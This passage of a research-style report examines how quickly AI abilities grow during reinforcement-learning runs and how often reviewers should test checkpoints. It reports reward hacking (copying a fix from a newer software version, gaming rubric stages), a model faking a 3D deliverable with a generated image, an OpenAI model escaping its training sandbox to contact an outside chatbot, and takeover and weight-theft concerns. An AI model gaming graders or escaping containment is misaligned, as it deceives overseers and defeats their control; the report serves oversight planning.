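With the fixed split, the GPUs reserved for updates were often idle. The flexible version averaged 1.6 hours a step, even though 61% of tasks had at least one attempt that lasted four hours or more. One reason is that the system makes several updates from attempts by the same version of the model, as DeepSeek did.

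Over those 75 hours, the model's score on building software projects rose from 52.5% to 58.5%, a gain of about 43 Elo points. R1-Zero completed nearly 4,000 steps in the same time.

Asynchronous training eases the time limit only to the extent that a run can use attempts begun before its latest updates. Suppose a task takes eight hours and the run can use attempts that began up to eight updates ago. It can then make one update an hour, so 200 updates would take just over eight days instead of 67. Ten thousand updates would still take almost 14 months.

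Learning from older attempts is risky because the model has changed since it made them. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) found that standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 asynchronous steps. Their method ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote it, and it trained stably for about 1,000 steps.

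Better scheduling can fix only part of the problem. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the updates made while the model is working on an attempt from those made while the finished attempt waits in a queue. A developer can shorten the queue, but an attempt at a long task will still be out of date by the time it ends. Software that discards old attempts may discard mostly long ones, so that the model learns mainly from short tasks. Quick tasks could also crowd out slow ones, although in two of *Frontis-MA1*'s asynchronous runs, the model practised every task about equally often.

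### How much one result can teach

Long tasks also give the model little information for the computation they use. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model gets from RL and from pretraining, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Late in pretraining, each token of text gives the model about 3 bits. In RL with a pass/fail score, the model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, or a million on a long agent task, to learn at most one bit.

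A result carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 at 10% and 0.08 at 1%. Hard tasks are therefore doubly inefficient, since the attempts are long and nearly all of them fail. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman, who makes a similar point about projects that last a month: each one would teach the model only a single bit.

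This limit is a poor guide to scores, as R1-Zero's training shows. Its 5.3 million attempts gave at most 5.3 million bits, or 0.7 megabytes, of information about which answers were right, and that was enough to raise its AIME score by 62 points. The base model's pretraining text contained about 5.5 terabytes of information at 3 bits a token, some eight million times as much.

The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains the mismatch by what the bits are about. Most of the information in pretraining concerns the exact wording of text, which rarely affects whether a model completes a task, whereas a pass/fail score is entirely about the task. As evidence, the post points out that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts gives it information on every token but works less well than RL. Ord's essay also concedes that some bits are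 worth far more than others. (The 10,000-fold estimate in Ord's other paper rests on test scores, so this reply doesn't affect it.)

The reply is convincing for tasks the model can already do sometimes. The post itself says that RL works only when the base model needs a fairly small change, and that a pass/fail score could not teach a model language from scratch. Ord's argument therefore matters most for long tasks that the model almost always fails, which include much open-ended work.

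Partial credit gives the model more to learn from. A grader that reports how many of ten requirements an attempt met can give 11 different scores, or at most 3.5 bits of information per attempt. More importantly, failed attempts no longer all get the same score. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained a model on 363 simulated office tasks that typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. With four attempts at each task, the model fully completed 16.8% of the tasks at least once, but earned some reward on 82.7% under their scoring.

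An attempt that met none of the requirements could still earn up to 0.40 of that reward's maximum of 1 for making at least six tool calls, using a variety of tools and ending normally. This can help a model start learning, but it also means that the training reward can rise without the work improving. On 40 office tasks kept out of training, the model's score rose from 10.0% (4 tasks) to 27.5% (11 tasks). That gain includes the effect of an earlier stage in which the model imitated another model's successful attempts.

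Scoring each stage of a task would give still more information, but Mehta and colleagues abandoned an early version of this because the model had learned to do well on the rewarded opening stages instead of finishing the task.

### Simulated workplaces and model graders

Developers try to restore the missing conditions by building training environments. An environment combines a simulated setting, such as a copy of a website or an office computer, with tasks and a way to score them. It can start thousands of attempts from the same point and reset after each one.

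Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this industry for Epoch AI around the start of 2026. Several of them put the price of a task at roughly $200 to $2,000, so 10,000 tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million, possibly far more than the computation for Xiaomi's run. One interviewee put the price of a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, reports that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI had bought hundreds.

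Poor environments waste that computation. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many copied websites are too buggy to be useful. Surge AI, which built the office tasks that Mehta and colleagues used, discarded 27 of its first 430 because they relied on outside services with usage limits or didn't run consistently. Tasks that are too hard or too easy are also less useful. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested replacing a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. Someone has to keep making harder tasks for open-ended work, whereas in chess an equally strong opponent keeps the game challenging.

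Xiaomi had AI agents do much of this work. One agent planned a workplace, and others filled it with files and databases and wrote stand-ins for the software. A reviewing agent checked that names, dates and totals agreed. Other agents then explored the workplace and wrote tasks for it, each with a rubric of yes-or-no requirements. A program checked exact requirements, such as a value in a database, and a language model judged the rest.

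The agents also tested the rubrics. Models of different abilities attempted the tasks, and a reviewer looked for requirements that rejected good work or accepted bad work. Agents then wrote solutions that looked right but didn't do the task, to see whether the rubrics would reject them.

When the results of work take a long time to appear, a rubric allows quick scoring by checking features of the work instead. A language model can judge within minutes whether a marketing plan has a budget and names its target customers, but not whether the plan will bring in sales. A model trained on these scores therefore learns to meet the criteria that the rubric's author expected to matter.

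Developers may also choose weaker graders to keep training fast. *Agent-R²* (2026) used RL on 1,000 artificial office tasks to train a small model to produce finished documents. The researchers thought a grader that used tools to check the work would be too slow for training, so they had a language model score the files against a rubric and reference files. In Xiaomi's run, grading took 12.7% of the computing used for the larger model's RL.

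A model can game even a score computed by a program. When Xiaomi's model had to repair an old version of some software, it sometimes downloaded a newer version and copied the fix. Xiaomi had another agent look for such shortcuts and closed the ones it found, repeating this until the agent found no more. During the final run, confirmed reward hacking stayed below 2% of attempts, counting only the cases that Xiaomi's auditing caught.

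Coding made up 68% of the tasks in that run, compared with 13% for visual design and 12% for general tool use. Developers can now train on more open-ended work, but Xiaomi still relied mostly on coding, where programs can check much of the result.

### Learning from live use

Real users supply tasks, so developers don't have to invent them. But the model usually attempts a live request only once, which leaves no other attempts to compare it with. Hou and colleagues deal with this by training a second network to predict the attempt's score. If it predicts 0.4 and the attempt succeeds with a score of 1, the attempt counts as 0.6 better than expected, and training makes its tokens more likely.

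Their method adapted well in a simulation of live learning where the environment changed over time. They also report its use in training GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 750 billion weights. Neither result shows that a model can learn quickly from real customers, who may give no score or one that depends on their mood or the model's manner. Live use also doesn't shorten the wait when the outcome takes months.

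Developers can turn real requests into practice tasks. Xiaomi collected software requests from its employees and had agents write tests for them. The model could then attempt each request many times without anyone waiting for the result. This restores fast scoring and repetition, but only for the parts of each request that the tests cover.

### Placing a domain between chess and running a company

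| Question | Closer to chess | Closer to running a company |
|---|---|---|
| How soon does a trustworthy score arrive? | Within seconds or minutes | After months or years |
| What decides the score? | A program applying exact rules | People who may disagree, or events partly outside the model's control |
| Can thousands of copies start from the same situation? | Yes | No, because each situation happens once |
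| What does another task cost? | Almost nothing | As much as a real project |
| How often does the model succeed now? | Often enough to learn from, roughly 3–70% of the time | Almost never |
| Can it raise the score without doing the work? | Rarely | Often |

Reviewers should pay most attention to the answers furthest from chess, because one slow condition can hold back a whole run. They should also apply the questions to individual tasks, not whole jobs, because the same manager may do very different tasks. Matching a company's invoices to its payments is close to chess, since a program can check the totals and a developer can generate as many examples as needed. Choosing which product to launch next year is much further from chess.

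Feedback in a domain can become faster when a developer builds a better simulator or grader for it. Reviewers should ask about new training environments before each run, because a skill that improved slowly in the previous run could improve much faster in the next.

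## Whether fast gains on checkable tasks carry over to other work

Slow feedback would matter less if a model could practise on maths and code, where scoring is quick, and then apply what it learned to work that is slow to score. Researchers call this transfer. They measure it by testing a model on some kinds of task before and after training it on another.

### One set of maths problems, two models

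Cheng and colleagues used RL to train two models on the same 48,000 maths problems. One was a Qwen base model with 14 billion weights, which they also used in their other experiments. The other was Gemma, a Google model with 12 billion weights, already trained to follow instructions.

| Test | Subject | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Competition maths | 75.5% to 87.4% | 80.9% to 82.9% |
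| AIME 2024 | Harder competition maths | 14.3% to 33.1% | 25.9% to 28.4% |
| CodeContests | Programming contests | 21.0% to 23.6% | 24.4% to 21.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.4% to 47.3% | 38.1% to 35.9% |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3% to 66.1% | 69.3% to 65.0% |
| ToolUse | Using software tools | 30.9% to 22.7% | 43.3% to 52.6% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 66.2% to 59.6% | 69.3% to 68.1% |
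| WildJailbreak | Refusing the right requests | 29.4% to 21.0% | 27.3% to 25.6% |

Both models improved on the four maths tests, except that Gemma dropped 0.2 points on one. On eight of the 14 other tests, including all five tests of knowledge and planning, one model improved and the other got worse. Both improved on two and both got worse on four. Some of the changes are small enough to be chance, but Qwen's 8-point loss on tool use and Gemma's 9-point gain probably aren't.

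The four tests on which both models lost points include the study's two safety tests. Qwen lost about 8 points on each, and Gemma lost less than 2. Reviewers who approved a model's safety behaviour before a training run therefore can't assume that it will be preserved, even if the model trains only on maths.

Cheng and colleagues use their model of strategy choice to explain why the results differ. The two AI models initially favour different strategies, so the same training towards strategies that work on maths can help one and hurt the other.

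### An earlier, more hopeful result

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that most of those that did well at maths had not carried their gains over to other subjects. Models trained by RL did better than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. To compare the two methods directly, the researchers applied both to the same Qwen base model and the same maths problems:

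| Average score | Before | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four maths tests | 28% | 54% | 50% |
| Four other reasoning tests | 30% | 51% | 45% |
| Four tests that need little reasoning | 46% | 53% | 21% |

They summarise transfer in an index:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain on maths)

A relative gain is the rise in a score divided by the starting score. The RL model's index was about 80 for other reasoning and 29 for tests that need little reasoning.

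The first of these figures depends heavily on one test's starting score. Dividing by the starting score gives the most weight to tests on which the model began near zero, and nearly 90% of the gain in other reasoning comes from ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Cheng and colleagues tested the same base model on ACPBench and got 54.3%. With that starting score, the index would fall from about 80 to about 14.

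Cheng and colleagues also took their maths problems from the collection that Huan and colleagues used. On IFEval, Qwen's score rose from 69.2% to 70.0% in the 2025 run but fell by nearly 7 points in the 2026 one. Training settings can apparently change the direction of transfer, even when the model and problems stay the same.

The damage from imitation is better established because both groups found it. After Gemma was trained to imitate a Qwen model's maths solutions, its score on the LiveCodeBench coding test fell from 30.5% to 8.9%.

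### From maths to conversation

Conversation has no right answer to check. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward between runs. Each run took about three hours on eight GPUs. On the conversation tests, a trained model's score was how often a language model judged its answers better than a reference model's.

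| Training | MATH-500 | HumanEval (coding) | Arena-Hard (conversation) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 26.5% | 4.3% |
| Maths, with checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 64.2% | 29.9% |
| Conversation, with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 79.4% | 61.2% |

Maths training improved coding as much as conversation training did, although the maths prompts contained almost no programming. It had a smaller effect on conversation, and Yin and colleagues describe the conversation gains from checked answers as levelling off far below those from a reward model. More of the same training doesn't seem to help, since another model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored only 65.0% on Arena-Hard.

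The gap looks smaller in Elo terms. Maths training added about 280 points on Arena-Hard and conversation training about 410, so maths training produced roughly two-thirds of the gain without any practice at conversation. Much of that shared gain may come from teaching a base model to give a proper answer at all, which would not help a model that already does so.

The conversation run also shows that scores on open-ended tasks can rise very quickly when a reward model supplies the feedback. But both the reward model and the judge estimated which answer people would prefer, and a single reply is very different from a finished piece of professional work.

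### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. Each comes with a brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

AI agents attempt the same projects, and trained human evaluators compare the results with the professional's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, like those developers use in training, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

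In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%, or 6 projects out of 240. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) give the later scores:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
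| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

The best score rose by about 580 Elo points in 13 months, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero gained roughly 510 on AIME in eight days. Points on different tests are not strictly comparable. More importantly, the 580-point rise spans many training runs, several new base models and changes to the agents' tools, so it doesn't show how fast any one model improved during training.

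The Center for AI Safety changed the tools a good deal for its tests of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Each agent got a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Some of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% must come from these changes, but nobody has published the new models' scores with the old set-up.

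Mazeika and colleagues also excluded from the index projects that need physical labour or contact with other people, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Overseers cannot estimate a model's score on the index from the length of programming task it can handle, because the models' success rate did not fall on projects that would take a person longer. The models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but failed at shorter jobs such as transcribing music.

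Employers' standards matter as well as clients'. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI. None of them, including Fable 5.2, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch is only one small employer, but this result is a reason to be cautious about reading 41.3% as the share of remote work that a company could hand over to AI.

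### Measuring the rise within one run

To find out how fast professional ability rises during training, a developer would have to test several checkpoints from one run on the same projects, with the same tools, budget and human judges. It would also need to publish the starting model's score and the hours between checkpoints. If it published maths and code scores for the same checkpoints too, outsiders could see whether professional work improves at the same time, later or not at all.

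In the hypothetical ten-day run, the developer might test the starting model and the checkpoints from days 3, 7 and 10. Running all 240 projects on each of these four versions could cost $144,000 at $150 a project, excluding judges' pay. The training run's machine time would cost $240,000 at $2 an accelerator-hour. At a pass rate near 40%, each score would have a standard error of about 3 points, so the test could detect a jump from 21% to 41% but not a gain of 2 points.

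Automated judging would be cheaper, but it isn't accurate enough yet. The Center for AI Safety built a judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. But it scored newer models too high, giving 17.9% to GPT-5.5 and 18.8% to Opus 4.8, where people gave 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce a good-looking picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file. Still, the automated judge put the models in nearly the right order, so a developer could use it to choose which checkpoints people should judge.

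### From AlphaZero to general ability

Without measurements like these, people who expect very fast general progress often argue from games. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A general method took a program past human level in hours.
2. A similar loop of attempts and scores can teach open-ended ability.
3. Nothing slows that loop much outside games.
4. So a general system could pass people within one training run.

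#### Premise 1: a general method passed human level in hours

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for this in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (MIRI, October 2017). "Foom" is a nickname for a sudden, enormous growth in an AI system's abilities, which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had debated since 2008. Hanson held that capable AI would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts, built by many companies. AlphaGo Zero was trained without the centuries of human knowledge about Go, had a simpler design than its predecessors and became stronger than all of them. Yudkowsky noted that it had not needed self-improvement, and admitted he had lost money betting against such fast progress.

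Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. He thinks broad ability comes from complex combinations of such tools, and that the success of one tool is little evidence of how soon anyone will combine enough of them.

DeepMind's AlphaZero method was general in the sense that it worked for chess, shogi and Go. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the network that learned chess could not play Go.

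Language models have since weakened Hanson's side of the argument, because a single network now does mathematics, programming and conversation. Hanson's 2017 estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress also looks far too long now that a model can complete 41% of a varied set of freelance projects. But Hanson gets some support from how developers train models. They buy hundreds of simulated websites and workplaces, and Microsoft trained separate specialist models before combining them, which looks more like assembling many parts than finding one master tool. Hanson was still sceptical of a sudden takeover by one system in a 2023 essay, *AI Risk, Again*.

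#### Premise 2: a similar loop can teach open-ended ability

David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, defend this premise in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that models that learn from human writing will run short of useful new material, and that future systems will learn mainly from the results of their own actions. The rewards would come from real-world measurements, such as exam results, sales or a user's heart rate. A second network would choose which measurements to reward based on what the user wants and adjust its choice when the user is dissatisfied.

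Other researchers try to create automatic scores where none exist. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) turns tasks such as creative writing and summarising into a game with a hidden spy. Players earn rewards for attracting few suspicion votes and for identifying the spy. Software can compute every reward from the votes and the spy's identity, without a human or a separate judge. But these scores measure success at the game, so a model could become good at avoiding suspicion without writing better summaries. Silver and Sutton's proposal has a similar weakness, since a measurement such as sales can rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work.

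The transfer experiments are more relevant to this premise than to the others. They are moderately strong evidence against its simplest version, in which a model practises only on maths and code and becomes better at everything else. The experiments used models with at most 14 billion weights, so a much larger model trained on a wider mixture of tasks might transfer more of what it learns.

The experiments are weak evidence against Silver and Sutton's version, in which the model practises on the open-ended work itself, and the conversation run slightly supports it. The Remote Labor Index shows that professional ability can rise quickly from one release to the next, but the gains could have come from transfer, direct practice on similar projects, better pretraining or better tools.

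Silver and Sutton both still favour learning from experience. Silver has left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company pursuing that approach. Sutton argued in a 2025 interview that language models are a poor starting point because they learn to imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions.

#### Premise 3: nothing slows the loop much

Yudkowsky conceded in 2017 that Go is a closed system in which a program can play itself, but replied that people needed centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. He argued that anyone who expects slow progress elsewhere has to assume that the world contains facts that even a very fast learner can't pick up quickly. He called this a "world-wrecking assumption", meaning that the world ends if people rely on it and it is false.

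That is an odd place to put the burden of proof, because the delay described in the previous section is easy to observe for many tasks. Silver and Sutton acknowledge the delay, giving the example of drug trials, which take time however well an AI designs the drug. They suggest that this could naturally slow self-improvement.

Yudkowsky's reply is stronger for work done entirely on a computer. A model can attempt a software project thousands of times in parallel, and people can often judge a design or a floor plan on the day it is finished. Premise 3 is therefore nearly true for much remote work, but false for farming, medicine and most of business. The rise in the Remote Labor Index can't show whether gains carry over to work with slow results, because the index excludes such projects.

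Yudkowsky has since become more worried. In a later discussion, he wrote that deep learning had generalised faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied, but he was confident of a sudden takeoff only for systems well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for halting the development of superhuman AI.

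#### The conclusion, and Christiano's case for gradual progress

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, wrote in the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that systems often go from very poor to excellent within days of training, but that this hardly matters for how suddenly AI changes the world. Christiano argued for comparing the finished system with the best one that anyone could have trained six months earlier. If a system is valuable enough to justify a huge training run, a slightly worse one would have been worth building sooner.

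The Remote Labor Index fits this picture fairly well. Models could do 8%, 16% and 21% of the projects before one could do 41%, so clients and governments had some warning. But the steps were large, with the score roughly doubling between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

Results from earlier models are much less reassuring to someone overseeing a particular run. Suppose the last released model completes 40% of the projects and the next one completes 60%. The public sees a moderate improvement, but reviewers need to know whether the new model gained those 20 points over two months or over a weekend, because that determines whether anyone had time to examine it during training.

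Christiano believes AI progress will be gradual but has never predicted that it will be slow or safe. In November 2026, Christiano told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The concern was that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. None of this requires a model to surpass people within a single run. A model could learn to game the grading over several ordinary runs, each starting from the weights the last one produced.

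## How often people need to look: setting the review interval

To turn a forecast into a schedule, reviewers first choose a threshold, a score the model should not pass until people have examined it and added any extra safeguards. They also need to know how long it takes to do a review and to stop the run, because the score can keep rising during both. These times determine the safety margin, which is how far below the threshold a review has to start. In the invented ten-day run, suppose the threshold is the contractors' 50% and a review takes two days.

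### Why the interval should grow during a run

When a score rises in a straight line against the logarithm of computation, the gain between two points depends only on the ratio between them:

gain = b · log₁₀(C₂ / C₁)

Going from 1,000 to 2,000 accelerator-hours brings the same gain as going from 50,000 to 100,000. On the invented run's 500 accelerators, the earlier doubling takes two hours and the later one just over four days. Reviews should therefore be close together early in a run and further apart later.

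The sigmoid isn't straight on this scale, but it has a steepest point, which limits how much the score can rise between reviews. Let f be the share of the possible gain that the model has already made. Each time computation grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), the score rises at a rate of

(A − R₀) · B · f · (1 − f)

where A is the ceiling, R₀ the starting score and B the steepness, as before. The product f(1 − f) is largest when the model has made half its gain, where it equals 1/4. The steepest slope is therefore

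s = (A − R₀) · B / 4

Between C₁ and C₂, the score can rise by at most s · ln(C₂/C₁). If d is the largest gain that reviewers will tolerate between reviews, the next one is due at

C_next = C · exp(d/s)

### The schedule for the invented run

The invented run has a ceiling of 80%, a starting score of 20% and a B of 1.5, so s is 0.60 × 1.5 / 4, or 0.225. That is 22.5 points per e-fold. With a limit of 5 points, exp(0.05/0.225) is 1.25, so people need to look again after every 25% increase in computation. Starting on day 1, that gives eleven reviews:

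| Day | Score | Hours since last review |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 29% | – |
| 1.2 | 31% | 6 |
| 1.6 | 35% | 7 |
| 1.9 | 39% | 9 |
| 2.4 | 43% | 12 |
| 3.0 | 48% | 15 |
| 3.8 | 53% | 18 |
| 4.7 | 58% | 23 |
| 5.9 | 62% | 28 |
| 7.4 | 66% | 35 |
| 9.2 | 69% | 44 |

The model passes the contractors on day 3.3, and the next review begins about 11 hours later.

A much looser rule would require one review for every fourfold increase in computation. After the review on day 1, at 29%, the next would come on day 4, at 54%, and would miss the crossing by most of a day. The one after that would fall on day 16, six days after the run ends.

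The interval rule can't start from zero, because a 25% increase on zero is zero. On this curve, one extra review at about 16 hours, when the model reaches 25%, would keep the first day within the limit. But Khatri and colleagues found that the sigmoid doesn't fit the earliest scores, so frequent automatic tests are a better safeguard at that stage.

Reviewers on day 3 can't tell whether the ceiling is 80% or 100%, but this affects the schedule much less than it affects the forecast. The curve with a 100% ceiling has a steepest slope of 0.272, which calls for a review after every 20% increase in computation. Using this steeper curve adds only two reviews, for a total of thirteen instead of eleven, and avoids reviewing too rarely if the ceiling turns out to be 100%.

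Using another developer's slope is riskier. Ord reads OpenAI's curves as rising 15 points for each tenfold increase in computation, which would suggest a review roughly every time computation doubles. In the invented run, the model could then gain about 17 points between reviews.

### How long serious tests take and what they cost

The shortest gap in the schedule is six hours, and few serious evaluations can be finished in that time. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of testing practice among major AI developers, says that comparing a model with earlier ones using mostly automated tests takes days. When a model is close to a threshold, testing it for particular dangerous skills can take a couple of weeks, or longer if the early results raise questions.

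Outside testers have often had less time than that. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. An AI model compiled the list and a person spot-checked it.

| Evaluation | Time |
|---|---|
| UK AISI, Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 working days |
| METR, GPT-4.5 | 7 days |
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | 8 days |
| METR, GPT-5 | 3 weeks |
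| EU code of practice, for most serious risks | At least 20 business days |

Twenty business days is four weeks, nearly three times the length of the invented run. Short access also limits what testers can conclude. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time. Some testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they now get days of access instead of weeks. Testers also often share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use.

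Automated tests are fairly cheap compared with training. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of running an AI agent once through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, at several hundred dollars. A similar test that includes images cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. Running that test at all eleven reviews would come to about $24,000, a tenth of the cost of the invented run's machine time. *EarlyEval* also offers a way to reduce testing costs by predicting how an attempt will end and stopping it early.

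New tests of dangerous skills can cost far more. The head of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Expert time is also scarce. Anthropic spent many hundreds of expert hours assessing the behaviour of one model, Claude Mythos Preview. If a full review took 500 hours, eleven would take one person almost three years. People can't do a full review at every point in the schedule, so most points have to rely on automatic tests, with someone reading the results.

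### How wide the safety margin should be

Suppose a two-day review begins on day 3.2, when the model scores 49%. On day 5.2, the reviewers correctly report that the checkpoint they reviewed was below the contractors' level. By then the model in training scores 60%, and it passed the contractors' level almost two days earlier.

A review must start by day 1.3, when the model scores 32%, to finish before the model reaches 50%, which is a margin of 18 points. If the threshold were the specialist's 68% instead, the review could start on day 6.4, at 64%, with a margin of only 4 points. A margin fixed in percentage points would therefore be too narrow early in the run or needlessly wide later.

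Reviewers can set a margin for any point in the run with

margin = s · ln((t + w) / t) + e

Here t is the training time so far, w is the longest possible wait (the interval between tests, plus the review and the time needed to stop the run), and e is the allowance for measurement error. For a two-day wait, the formula gives 21 points on day 1.3 and 6 points on day 6.4, before adding e. Both are slightly larger than necessary because the formula assumes the steepest slope throughout.

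Developers' existing safety buffers are coarser than the review intervals needed within a single training run. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that evaluations can't run constantly, and describes buffers measured in months or in "effective compute", which is computation adjusted for improvements in method. A buffer of several months may suit a series of releases, but it is too long to be useful within a ten-day run.

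The margin also has to allow for tests that fail to reveal an ability the model has. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled this delay. If tests are equally sensitive at every level, the probability that they reveal a crossing is

1 − exp(−k(y − y*))

where y is the model's true level, y* is the threshold and k is the sensitivity of the tests. Suppose k is 0.2 per percentage point. When the model is 5 points past the threshold, the tests have a 63% chance of showing it, and at 15 points they have a 95% chance. Reviewers who want to be 95% sure of an alarm by the time the model reaches 50% would need to set the alarm at 35%, before allowing any time for a review.

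Bova and colleagues recommend spending on tests both near the current estimated level and for more severe dangers, so that a long rise can't go unnoticed because of a gap in the tests. Their calculation puts every danger on a single scale, but real abilities don't fit neatly on one.

A margin helps only if something measurable changes before the dangerous ability appears. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that many safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) assume this will happen. The jumps described earlier show that this assumption can be wrong.

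There is also a case for a wide margin even when the threshold is clear. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares waiting for a dangerous model to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, even though the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Westover is writing about AI development as a whole, but the same problem has occurred within a single run.

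### Pausing, holding back the checkpoint, or waiting for an alarm

Pausing training keeps the model from changing while people examine it. In the invented run, idle chips would cost $24,000 a day at $2 an accelerator-hour, unless the developer had other work for them. Pausing for two days at each of the eleven reviews would more than triple both the length of the run and its machine costs. A single two-day pause just below an important threshold would cost $48,000.

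The developer also needs to know that the pause will work. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the internet restrictions on its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

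OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the company has since built a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* explains that the software generating the output has to check with this system before it continues, so a job can be stopped even if it doesn't follow an instruction to stop. The delay of up to 35 seconds is due to temporarily stored permissions.

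On day 3.2 of the invented run, stopping two and a half hours late would add only 0.7 points to the score. A delay like that therefore has little effect on a capability margin, but it could allow serious harm if the model is already attacking another system.

Another option is to block use of the new checkpoint while people test it. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, keeping the first usable version out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours. A team ran about a dozen lighter assessments in parallel. These included replaying a week of real coding requests and checking whether the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous skills. The team found no evidence of coherent harmful goals, and research leaders allowed the model into the internal tools.

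The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic's automated auditor had trouble imitating very long working sessions, and the worst behaviours were too rare to show up reliably in a small sample. Limiting access to a small group also reduced the variety of situations testers could try. Anthropic still considers the limited-access testing window worthwhile and plans to repeat it, with a practice run on an earlier checkpoint.

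Barring a checkpoint from use does not prevent harm during training. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that a model with unintended goals could sabotage research or try to copy its weights outside the company before any release. Axios reports that Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, has made a similar argument for outside testing during training.

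The option that takes the least staff time is to run automatic tests throughout and call people in when a result needs attention. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers using quick tests as leading indicators and running fuller tests after an unusual jump. OpenAI monitors behaviour similarly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's software inspects the model's internal activity at every token and passes possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computation used to generate the output it covers.

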